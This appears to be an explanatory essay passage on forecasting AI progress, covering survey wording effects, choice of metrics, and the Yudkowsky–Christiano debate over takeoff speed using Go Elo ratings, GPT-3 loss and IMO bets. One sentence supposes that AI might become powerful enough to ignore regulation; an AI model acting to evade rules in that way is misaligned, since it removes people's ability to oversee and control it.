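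Survey forecasts of advanced AI depend on how the question is worded. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task and when they would have fully automated human labour. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. The questions sound similar, but the second also depends on how fast employers adopt AI. Even with the same definition, reframing the question could move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

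Many forecasts concern only one kind of ability. The essay on y-axes advises people to replace general questions with specific ones where they can. Someone who wants to know whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk could follow reported attacks, the price of insurance against them, newly published software flaws and the results of hacking tests. Each measure is imperfect, but a forecaster can make testable predictions about it.

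### A metric chosen afterwards

Another problem with having many measures is that someone can look back at a sudden change and find one that makes it look gradual. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in a series of online conversations in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises the debate.

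Christiano expected AI to speed up economic growth in stages instead of one sudden jump, and he chose world output as his measure. He predicted that output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. He argued that whenever people can build something powerful, they could probably have built a slightly weaker but already valuable version a little earlier.

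Yudkowsky replied that a smooth trend may not help people living through it. Astral Codex Ten illustrates his point with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only indirectly. In the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports a better benchmark score, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Researchers later find the right metric and see that the AI improved at the same rate all along. Yudkowsky also thought that economic output was a poor early warning, because regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy until AI was powerful enough to ignore the rules.

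Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure AI progress in general, and asked what the vertical axis of such a graph would be. Christiano suggested several measures, including the computing power needed for a fixed task, the revenue from a fixed investment and, for games, Elo points gained per year. Yudkowsky agreed that the computing power measure would be interesting, but saw no clear connection to anything important.

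The game of Go gave them a concrete test. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo surprised many people by beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Christiano measured earlier progress in stones, a traditional unit of skill in Go. Yudkowsky worried that someone had picked this unit in hindsight because it made AlphaGo look predictable. Christiano answered that his chart dated from 2014.

The jump still showed on that chart. By Christiano's rough figures, Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year, but AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend. He attributed the jump to DeepMind's large team, since individual programmers had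 written much of the earlier software. Because he had not chosen the chart to fit the result, it could be evidence against his own expectation of steady progress.

They had the same disagreement about GPT-3. Its prediction loss was perhaps a year or two ahead of the trend, which one side took as evidence of fairly steady progress. Critics replied that nobody had used the loss curve to predict GPT-3's abilities, such as learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Christiano offered to predict benchmark scores, revenue or jobs instead, and asked Yudkowsky to name his own measures in advance. Yudkowsky said the milestones he cared about were much easier to recognise afterwards than to define beforehand.

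Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one event they could both forecast. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level results. Someone who had trusted both views equally should then have favored Yudkowsky's by at least 2 to 1, which is a real but modest shift. Christiano had first suggested asking about the contest's hardest problem, usually the sixth. Neither company's system solved the sixth problem that year, so the answer to his original question would probably have been no.
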